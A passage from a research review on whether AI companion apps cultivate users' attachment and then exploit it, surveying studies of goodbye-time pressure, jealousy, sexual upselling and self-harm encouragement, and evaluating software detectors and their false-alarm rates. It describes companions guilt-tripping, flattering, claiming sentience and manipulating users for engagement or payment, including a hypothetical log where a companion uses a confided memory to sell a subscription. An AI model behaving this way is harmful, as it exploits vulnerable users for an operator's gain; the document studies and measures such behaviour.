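| 40 | Mara says she can't afford the subscription any more. Robin writes, "You mean so much to me. Your mother packed while you were out. Please don't do that to me." It offers a yearly plan, and Mara buys it. | The confidence from day 3 returns as leverage. Mara spends money she had said she could not afford. |

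A program that searched for affectionate sentences would find the same four in both logs. Mara could also be equally attached to Robin in both, or more attached in the first, where Robin treats her better.

The second log meets the four conditions only because it contains both day 3 and day 40. If it had stopped on day 39, the annotator would have found some signs of cultivation and no exploitation. If day 3 were missing, the last message would still be a cruel appeal to guilt, but nobody could tell where Robin got the detail about the packing. Mara might have brought it up a minute earlier by saying that cancelling made her feel like her mother.

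Days 16 and 24 strengthen the case but are not essential, since a companion that was warm every day for 39 days and then used the packing against her would also meet the conditions.

The annotation establishes what Robin's messages did, not why.

### What does not carry over

A 2017 review cited by Fitz-Gibbon and colleagues found 22 definitions of coercive control, so there is no single definition to match against a log. Many of them require fear, which is the hardest part to apply to AI. According to CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian research centre on violence against women and children, coercive control depends on the victim believing that disobedience will be punished. The threat has to be credible, but it does not have to be carried out.

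Robin cannot hit Mara, wait outside her work or lock her in. De Freitas and colleagues tested a message in which the companion described grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go. One participant asked whether it was threatening them and another called it a weirdo, but the companion could not physically restrain anyone. A companion can more credibly threaten to be cold, to suffer or to disappear. Mara may dread all of these without fearing for her safety. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* accepts serious distress in place of fear of violence, but other definitions may not.

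Robin and Mara also have no shared home, children or bank account. This matters for coercive control as Stark described it, because a man who shares a woman's home can check what she eats, whom she sees and when she gets back. An AI companion generally has only the information the user gives it or the app can access, and it has few ways to enforce a rule. The difference matters less for weaponised attachment, since many of the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed lived apart from their partners.

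Fear in a companion's log is therefore likely to be fear of losing the companion. Nguyen and colleagues give this fear its own label, which covers panic or grief about being cut off from the AI or finding that its memory or personality has changed.

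## What have studies of AI companions found?

There is good evidence that AI companions can become intense early on, and that many press users to stay when they say goodbye. There is much less evidence that they alternate warmth with cruelty or exploit a bond they have built. None of the studies below describes a log like Mara's second one, in which a companion learns about a painful memory and weeks later uses it to sell a subscription, but researchers have found most elements of this pattern separately.

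### Who makes the first move?

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts, which they chose in response to prompts such as "a bedtime conversation". Six participants had the relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than a companion app.

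Several users said that the AI had escalated the relationship. One woman's AI ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked about the phrase, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. One man had set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion climbed into his bed.

These accounts suggest that an AI sometimes leads, whereas in the earlier finding about declarations of love, chatbots mostly followed the user. But the accounts rely on memory and are ambiguous. When an AI thanked its "human partner" for help with an essay, the phrase may only have meant a collaborator, and the woman's question may have introduced the romantic meaning.

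In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm, chatbots also often expressed romantic interest. On average, about 9% of the chatbot's messages to each person did so, and 14 of the 19 people received at least five such messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto" their users. This is a claim about the companies' purpose, but the evidence is users' memories and the excerpts they chose, which show what the systems did much better than why. Participants described similar behaviour in products from competing companies, which could mean that the companies have the same incentive or that their models learned the same patterns from human writing.

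### Confidences and special understanding

Some companions won trust by making up a personal history. One autistic man told his companion that his family did not understand his autism. It replied that its own family had seemed to hate that it was autistic. He told Chen and Hiniker that this helped him and the companion relate to each other, and that the service was worth $40 because it was good for his mental health.

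The companion's painful stories could not have been true, unlike those told by the men in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study. But the man did not report that it later used what he had confided against him, and he thought the money was well spent. If he were simply a satisfied customer, this would be cultivated attachment without exploitation. However, he had also tried to leave the app and went back because the animated characters seemed so lifelike.

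Participants said that their companions ended almost every message with another question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better. The conversation could have ended naturally there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling. Such questions keep people talking and get them to disclose more. On their own they are weak evidence of cultivation, because good listeners also ask them and an assistant helping with a spreadsheet may ask just as many questions.

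Claims of special understanding are easier to count. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbot claimed in an average of 7.7% of its messages that it understood or supported the user in a way that others did not. Seventeen of the 19 people received at least five such messages. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a gentler version. When her parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion said that they might not understand how precious it was to her and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood her.

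Sometimes the attachment comes mostly from the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and summarised recurring patterns. The researchers analysed 4,150 conversations in which the user seemed moderately or severely attached. These users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, though many treated it as a romantic partner.

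People in one group of severely attached users had written long instructions and "memory files" that gave Claude a name, an anniversary and a shared history with them. More than half of these users said the relationship was real and not role play. An affectionate reply in one of these logs is weak evidence that Anthropic or the model cultivated the attachment, because the user had asked for such replies in writing.

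### Coldness, jealousy and isolation

Traumatic bonding requires cruelty as well as kindness, and only a few people in these studies described both from the same companion.

One woman's companion on Character.AI seemed like a gentleman at first. Later it told her that she looked like an idiot and should change out of a dress she had put on for a party. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill man in a book the woman did not know, so its change in behavior may have followed the book's plot.

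Another woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Of everything Chen and Hiniker report, this looks most like withdrawal for gain. But the limit applied to all messages, so the operator would have made money from the arguments whether or not anyone there had planned them. A tendency for arguments to start when her free messages were running low would be more suspicious, and that could be checked in her full log.

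*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to describe the same 16 people, reports that 13 of them had conflicts with their companions. Conflict need not involve cruelty, and some of the frustration was with technical failures. One man did not bother telling his companion about an argument with his mother, because the companion kept losing the context and he would have had to explain everything again. Zhang and colleagues' Replika excerpts also include insults, but seldom show what came before or after them.

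Researchers may have found little alternation between warmth and coldness partly because they weren't looking for it. Moore and colleagues' 28 labels don't cover coldness or withdrawal. None of the researchers measured whether users became more attached after a companion turned cold and then warm again, as the theory of traumatic bonding predicts they would.

The evidence on isolation is mixed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had both a boyfriend and an AI companion, and she started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the companion acted so jealous. When she travelled to see him, it sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and saying "I could be better". Another participant's companion told her that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, and added that until then she would always have it. That could be reassurance or a mild attempt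 to keep her, and it's impossible to tell which from one message.

General assistants can also turn users against their partners, even without expressing jealousy. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which users asked Claude to judge their partners. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them, and some users ended relationships as a result. This could be very good advice for a woman whose partner is controlling her, but both Claude and the model that later classified the conversations had only the user's side of the story.

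### Pressure at goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained one. The rate rose with conversation length, to more than half in some of the longest.

They then audited six popular companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every conversation, so no real user was trying to leave. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and two of them classified the app's reply using the six tactics described in the last section.

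| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The later version of the paper reports that 37.4% of replies were manipulative, which is the figure for the first five apps combined. For all six apps, the figure is 31%. An earlier version gave 43%. The researchers may have included different apps in that version, since the top four in the table average 43%, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

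These percentages cover only replies to goodbyes, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. If users said goodbye in 12% of conversations and 37% of the replies were manipulative, about 4% of all conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. On apps with millions of users, that would still be a lot of conversations.

The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Language about physically restraining the user appeared in 13%.

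Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Its result shows that a companion can be supportive without being clingy. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is a single app and differs from the others in more than its aims. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, for example, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and the people who created those characters may have made some of them clingy.

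### Does the pressure work?

De Freitas and colleagues also ran four experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. The person could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

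| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says it exists solely for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

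All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages people sent after Jessie hinted that it had more to say. It is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after the neutral farewell. The time they stayed rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

People answered questions about how they had felt. Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five messages, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short, irritated replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43% they were polite about it, as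 when one person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

The message that most resembles using a bond as leverage, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", had the smallest effect. Guilt did not explain any of the results either. This makes sense, because people hardly form a bond in 15 minutes. The experiment shows that a companion can delay a near-stranger's exit through the person's curiosity and politeness. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find the needy message much harder to ignore, or might have learned to dismiss it.

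In the final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, speak badly of it and hold the company legally liable. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects. A company that wanted to keep its users for years would have a reason to remove such messages, so their presence is slightly weaker evidence of a deliberate plan. But a company that measured only session length might never notice the harm to its reputation.

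### Sex, money and time

People complained about Replika's sexual advances years before the audit. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. After removing the shortest and longest reviews, they kept the 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and the researchers confirmed 800 of these.

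Of these 800 complaints, 177 described persistent misbehaviour, such as advances that continued after the user objected. Another 106 were about unwanted photos that Replika had sent or asked for. In 93, users described what the researchers call a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the app seemed to entice them to pay for an upgrade; one reviewer called it "an AI prostitute requesting money".

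In a study of companion chatbot reviews, 22% of 800 complaints described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Drexel University's summary of the research, incorrectly reports this as 22% of users. The complaints made up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, and the rate among all users is unknown because most never write a review.

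According to Drexel University, the advances continued whatever relationship the user had selected, even sibling or mentor, which makes it hard to argue that Replika was only following the user's lead. Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the research, thinks the company probably trained the model on users' conversations, including sexual ones that some users had not minded. If she is right, Replika may have picked up the behaviour from willing users and repeated it with unwilling ones without anyone at Luka intending it, though Luka would still have received the money for the upgrades.

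A sexual teaser before a paywall is a form of pressure, but it doesn't require attachment and could work on someone who had just downloaded the app. About one in ten of the complaints concerned misbehaviour early on. The reviews could rarely have shown how a relationship developed, because the researchers had removed every review longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

A companion could also gain more of the user's time for its operator. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. The researchers compared messages at the same relative point in their conversations. Halfway through, for example, a conversation of 200 messages always has 100 left, while a conversation of 20 has 10. The result therefore shows that romantic messages tend to appear in longer conversations,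 but not whether romance made the conversations longer or people needed a long conversation to get to romance.

### How often does serious harm appear in logs?

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what the person did afterward, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* for these harms.

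Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms.

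Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user seemed more attached. One possible reason is that attached users put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests, which would also make them easy to exploit. Another is that people in a crisis are more likely both to become attached and to be misled.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average only where users had apparently acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many conversations with this potential, and one that trained its model on user approval could end up with more of them.

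Moore and colleagues' logs, from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide, show what the rare severe cases can look like. The chatbots flattered the user in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in about 21%. One user who was writing a screenplay became attached to a recurring character and fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters. Another showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

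These 19 people came forward because of the harm, and many belonged to a support group, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users. The same is true of the 185 first-hand and second-hand reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 102 of which involved delusions. Sharma and colleagues' figures come from ordinary use of a general assistant, but a companion app could have much higher rates.

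The harm in both sets of logs came mostly from flattery, false claims and bad advice. These can seriously harm a user even if no one gains from the user's attachment, for example when a chatbot tells a man he has invented faster-than-light travel.

### The evidence of benefit

Citing their own earlier research, De Freitas and colleagues report that AI companions can also reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

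Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Michael Heinz and others of Therabot, a therapy chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms improved significantly more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list, but this doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. By contrast, Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised experiment by Jiaming Jiang and others, in which an AI relationship took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups of people.

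Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants were glad to have their companions. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent hers a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant, which she later found, and claimed it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the business trip was made up, but said she no longer felt lonely in that moment.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* also describes people who left without much trouble. One woman turned to an AI after breaking up with a human partner and gradually stopped using it as she recovered. A man who had relied on his companion during his exams found afterwards that he didn't really need her. Some of the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed found staying away much harder.

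Comfort does not rule out exploitation, since Amelia had many happy moments with the man who abused her. But a user whose log shows nightly visits may come back because the companion helps, and an annotator who treats every return as a sign of control will often be wrong. The experiments on benefit are also limited, because we can't infer the effects of two years with a commercial companion from a week with one that researchers built.

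### Has anyone followed one bond from start to finish?

None of these studies traces a single bond from cultivation to exploitation. The closest case is the woman whose gentlemanly companion began insulting her, then threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. She was frightened, even though she knew it was not a person, and afterwards she was scared to try another AI relationship.

Her account nearly meets the four conditions from the last section. She describes a companion that won her affection with early charm and later used her concern for it to pressure her into staying when she wanted to leave. But this is one person's memory of a relationship that lasted between three and six months, with a character written to have a troubled past. The published excerpts do not show whether the early charm and the later threat were connected, or whether the model would have made the same threat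 to someone it had just met. It might have, because in De Freitas and colleagues' audit the apps were already pleading with users after four exchanges.

Most of the other studies could not have found the whole pattern. The audit stopped after one reply, and the first experiment lasted less than half an hour. Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately, so they could not have connected something a user confided in March with a demand in June.

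Moore and colleagues have the most suitable material. One person's logs contain 121,415 messages over 583 days. But the program that labelled the messages was given each one with only the three before it, and none of the labels covers making someone feel guilty for saying goodbye, threatening to leave or asking for money. The researchers also read the logs themselves, with delusions and other harms to mental health in mind. Someone could reread the logs for cases where a chatbot uses what a person confided earlier as leverage. This would probably have to be the same team or someone working with them, because they are not releasing the full logs, to protect the people who shared them.

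## How accurately can software detect the pattern?

A few researchers can read 19 people's logs, but an operator with millions of users would need software to choose which logs people should read. Current software recognises many single behaviours well, such as a user saying that nobody else understands them. No one seems to have tested it on the whole sequence of cultivating attachment and then exploiting it. If that sequence is rare, even an accurate detector would flag far more harmless logs than real cases.

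### How researchers build and test a detector

Researchers start with a codebook that defines each behaviour and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Several people then independently label the same conversations, and researchers measure how much the labels agree. Simple percentage agreement is misleading because two people who each labelled a random 10% of messages would agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore use scores that correct for chance, such as kappa and alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

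The agreed labels become the answer key. The detector, now usually a language model with a definition in its instructions, labels the same conversations. Precision is the share of its flags that match the key, and recall is the share of the real cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

A detector's measured accuracy is only as reliable as the labels it is scored against. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one annotator sorted companion conversations into nine categories, eight of them unsafe. Six language models did the same, and their combined answers had an agreement score of 0.59 with the annotator's. The annotator then revised the labels using the models' answers as a reference. This may have corrected mistakes, but it also favors detectors that resemble those six models.

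### Detecting overreliance in users

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test. They used 44 published papers to list 14 behaviours that may signal emotional overreliance, and another 69 papers to list 35 kinds of harm. Three to five annotators read each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers kept a label if most annotators accepted it.

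At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained about 61% of those messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure does not mean that most of these users relied on AI too much. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, which occurred in 58 of the 72 conversations with any label, followed by talking about one's private life. Many people would do both with a companion they simply enjoyed. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

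The harm labels need similar care, because they do not show that the AI did anything wrong. When one companion encouraged a user to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers counted this as a negative emotion linked to the AI, though the companion's advice may have been good.

Annotators agreed fairly well, with a median alpha of 0.76 across the 36 labels that the researchers could score. The raw agreement percentages are harder to interpret. The label for claims that the AI is irreplaceable has an alpha of 0.71 but raw agreement of only 67%. A yes-or-no label needs raw agreement of at least about 86% to reach that alpha, so the two figures probably cover different sets of messages.

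The researchers then tested three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, on their own computers to keep the conversations private. Each detector looked for one behaviour in one message and could see up to five messages on either side. A detector passed if its F1 was at least 0.70 for recognising the behaviour's presence, and its average F1 for recognising presence and absence was at least 0.80. At least one detector passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The table gives the best result for nine of the behaviours.

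| User's behaviour | Messages | Conversations | Annotator agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about their private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
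| Lets it judge their feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Says it relieves their loneliness | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Says they need other people less | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results are promising but optimistic, because the researchers tried 24 configurations for each behaviour and reported the best without checking it on fresh conversations. Recall for loneliness was always 0, 0.5 or 1, so its perfect score may rest on two messages.

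The two behaviours that every detector missed are the closest to the effects of coercive control. A user who no longer needs other people may be isolated, and one who can't stop returning may have lost some freedom to leave. Both behaviours were very rare in the sample. Nguyen and colleagues add that identifying compulsive return requires evidence from several sessions, which a detector given 11 messages cannot have.

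Precision would also be lower in real use, because positive messages are rarer there than in the test sets, where they made up one in five. In the full sample, only 1.6% of users' messages showed trust in the AI's personal advice. If the best detector for that behaviour raised false alarms at the same rate in the full sample, its precision would fall from 89% to about 33%. The real figure may be higher, since half of the negative messages in the test were deliberately difficult.

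All 14 labels describe what the user does, which is a more basic limitation for detecting weaponised attachment. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe object to this focus on the victim. One user in the sample told a companion that she felt "really guilty" about not making more time for it. A detector can flag her guilt, but the label doesn't record whether the companion had encouraged it.

Software can also label the companion's messages. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses a language model to classify how Character.AI and Replika companions respond to vulnerable users. The labels were stable whether the model saw 8, 12 or 16 turns of context. This supports using the model to judge single replies, but it doesn't show that the model can link messages sent months apart.

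### Detecting manipulation by the other speaker

Other researchers have built detectors for the person or chatbot doing the manipulating. For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues had students label 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. The students' agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are only of historical interest. Film dialogue is also stylised, which is why later datasets use reality television (*SELF-PERCEPT*, 2025) or web videos (*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, 2025).

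Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots directly in *ChatbotManip*. They had language models write conversations in which a chatbot used a named manipulative tactic, tried to persuade the user, or was simply helpful. Seven people annotated 553 of these conversations. Agreement among the annotators was 0.61 on whether the chatbot was manipulative at all, but only 0.24 on emotional blackmail, which includes threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship.

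The best model Contro and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.91 for manipulation in general and 0.46 for emotional blackmail. The published percentages suggest that annotators considered about two-thirds of the conversations manipulative, so the first score is only modestly better than the 0.80 or so that a program would have scored by flagging every conversation. The same percentages imply that Gemini flagged roughly 30% of the harmless conversations. Contro and colleagues warn that monitoring at scale would probably produce too many false positives.

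Raters agree much more when the question is narrow. De Freitas and colleagues asked two raters to classify a single reply to a goodbye, and their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.91 on every app. A codebook for weaponised attachment should therefore ask narrow questions wherever possible. Raters will answer "Did the companion mention something the user had confided?" more consistently than "Was the companion manipulative?"

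A speaker's purpose can't be reduced to such a small question. In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) tried to infer it from 1,063 courtroom dialogues, some of them from staged television courts. Their system first summarises what each speaker is trying to achieve, then uses separate components to decide whether anyone is manipulative, who it is and which techniques they use. It achieved an F1 of 0.73 for detecting manipulation and 0.60 for identifying the main manipulator, and its accuracy in identifying techniques was about 26%.

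Inferring intent may have contributed little to these scores. Intent inference without the later components gave an F1 of 0.46 for naming the manipulator, slightly below the 0.49 the same model achieved when given five worked examples. The full system also included a model trained on courtroom dialogues, which could explain much of its advantage. In the published example, the system inferred that the plaintiff's "intent" was to recover $3,375 she said she was owed. She had openly told the court this, so the example doesn't show whether the system could infer an AI companion's hidden aim.

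*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies, including dependency and emotional blackmail, in simulated four-turn conversations. The models wrote out private reasoning before each reply, and the judge used this reasoning, which ordinary logs don't contain, to help identify hidden intentions.

### What grooming detectors can teach

Online grooming is the closest human precedent, because an adult builds a child's trust and then exploits it. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) profiled the language of each stage of grooming so that a classifier could look for it. In a 2012 research competition, one system reached an F-score of 87.3% for finding suspicious conversations and telling the predator from the victim, according to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*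 (2020).

That score is also out of date, but the problem with the data is still relevant. Many of the chats were between offenders and adults posing as children. Hardly any of these offenders patiently built a relationship, since the men tended to move on if they didn't quickly get what they wanted. The competition therefore provides little evidence of how well software detects slow cultivation.

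Timing is another difficulty. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) points out that most grooming detectors work only on complete conversations. Labels for whole chats also don't show which messages were dangerous, so the researchers labelled the strategy in each turn. Similar labels could help with AI companions, but an early warning would be harder to justify. An adult stranger courting a child is alarming whatever happens next, whereas many people choose a companion app for affection.

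### One million conversations

Suppose an operator checks a million conversations, and 1 in 1,000 contains the pattern. The detector finds 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity, or recall) and clears 95% of the harmless conversations (its specificity). These figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the true base rate.

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 real cases. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 conversations, which is 49,950 false alarms. Of its 50,850 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 1.8%.

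A second review can raise precision a lot. Suppose reviewers exactly as accurate as the detector examine every flagged conversation, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They would confirm 810 real cases but also wrongly confirm about 2,498 false alarms, so precision would rise to about 24%. The two stages together would miss 190 real cases, compared with 100 for the detector alone.

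| How common the pattern is | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Precision after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 97% |

The second review would also take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, 50,850 conversations would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people, and ten minutes is too short to review a long relationship. The reviewers' mistakes would probably be correlated with the detector's, because a passage misclassified by the software may mislead a person too. If reviewers cleared only 80% of the false alarms, precision after review would be about 7.5%. Reviewers would help more if they could read the user's whole history and not just the flagged excerpt.

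Moore and colleagues did this kind of review for the most serious labels in their logs, after requiring a higher confidence score for those labels to reduce false alarms. Reviewers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the software had flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Both rates are far above 1.8%, partly because such thoughts were probably much more common in these logs than among ordinary users.

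Commercial detectors have the same problem with base rates. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for platforms. On invented English cases of romance fraud, it caught 85.5% of the harmful messages and flagged none of the harmless ones, performing much better than the general content filters discussed earlier.

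But the test included fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. Using the cautious end of both error ranges, Tuzhykov calculates that precision could be as low as 20% if 1 message in 100 were harmful. At 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 2.4%. The detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless conversations if half its flags in the million-conversation example were to be right. Showing a rate that low with reasonable confidence would take more than 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

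Tuteliq Detect caught 58.8% of love-bombing cases, its lowest rate for any subtype. This makes sense because loving words look harmless on their own, but the result is tentative, as each subtype had at most 37 cases.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Someone who talks to an AI companion on 100 nights, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each night, has a 99% chance of at least one. Weaponised attachment develops over a whole relationship, so it makes more sense to judge the user's entire history once than to count the nights the software flagged.

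### Where the mistakes come from

Fiction is probably the largest source of error on companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues removed purely role-played transcripts by hand, but a detector on a live app would have to recognise them itself. Even careful readers can't always tell role-play from sincere conversation. One of the 12 conversations with observable harm centred on a fictional break-up, in which the AI played a former partner who kept seeking attention. The user's anger or jealousy might have been real, acted or both.

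Some users ask for a possessive character. If a man writes in the settings that his AI girlfriend should hate his friends, her jealous messages may look just like ones that nobody requested, so the detector needs the settings as well as the messages. His request also doesn't mean he would accept any jealous message later. He may enjoy jealousy in a story but object when the character tells him to cancel a real dinner, so the detector would have to identify when he stops treating the messages as role-play.

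Session times help with detection, but they cannot show why a user stayed away. A week's silence could mean that the user tried to leave and was drawn back, or that they went on holiday.

Deleted messages create a similar problem, because a missing message may be the confession or provocation that explains a later one. A detector could report that messages are missing if the app records deletions, but it should not treat the remaining messages as a complete history.

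Culture affects the labels used to measure accuracy, as Tan and colleagues warned about their own. Nguyen and colleagues studied English-speaking adults, and all five annotators were co-authors. Moore and colleagues excluded eight non-English logs. High agreement within a small team can mean only that its members share the same norms.

Language may be less of a problem. Tuteliq Detect found at least as large a share of harmful cases in Ukrainian, alone or mixed with other languages, as in English. However, the same instructions produced the test cases in every language, so the test could hardly reveal different ideas about love or jealousy. The model that wrote the text may matter more. Recall was only 68% on 28 harmful cases written by a model family that Tuzhykov had not used for the main test. A detector may therefore become less accurate when an operator changes the model behind its companion.

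### The cost of a wrong flag

How accurate the software needs to be depends on what happens after a flag. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a false alarm can cause harm if the app interrupts a relationship the user finds supportive. They want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses and don't think automated detection alone can justify a drastic one. At 1.8% precision, an operator might reasonably use flags to choose conversations for review, but it would be reckless to cut users off from their companions on that basis.

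Showing the flag to the user is a milder response. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype that highlights wording in a chatbot's reply, names the tactic and suggests a possible hidden incentive behind it. The user can disagree, and often has information the software lacks, such as having asked the chatbot to play a jealous character. But the suggested incentive is a guess about someone's purpose, and a user who is already attached may not be able to judge it well.

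Detection also requires the operator to analyse intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep the results as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. In the training experiment described earlier, a model learned to pick out the few simulated users who were easiest to exploit. A reliable detector of dependence would let an operator identify the real users who would find it hardest to leave.

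## What evidence beyond the transcript would show deliberate design?

Even a perfect detector could only find logs in which a companion cultivated a user's attachment and then exploited it. To show that anyone had planned this, investigators would have to experiment on the model, examine its internals, or read the company's records. Experiments can show what makes a model produce a message, but little about what people at the company wanted. The records are more direct evidence of that, but they are much harder to get.

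### When researchers know the instruction

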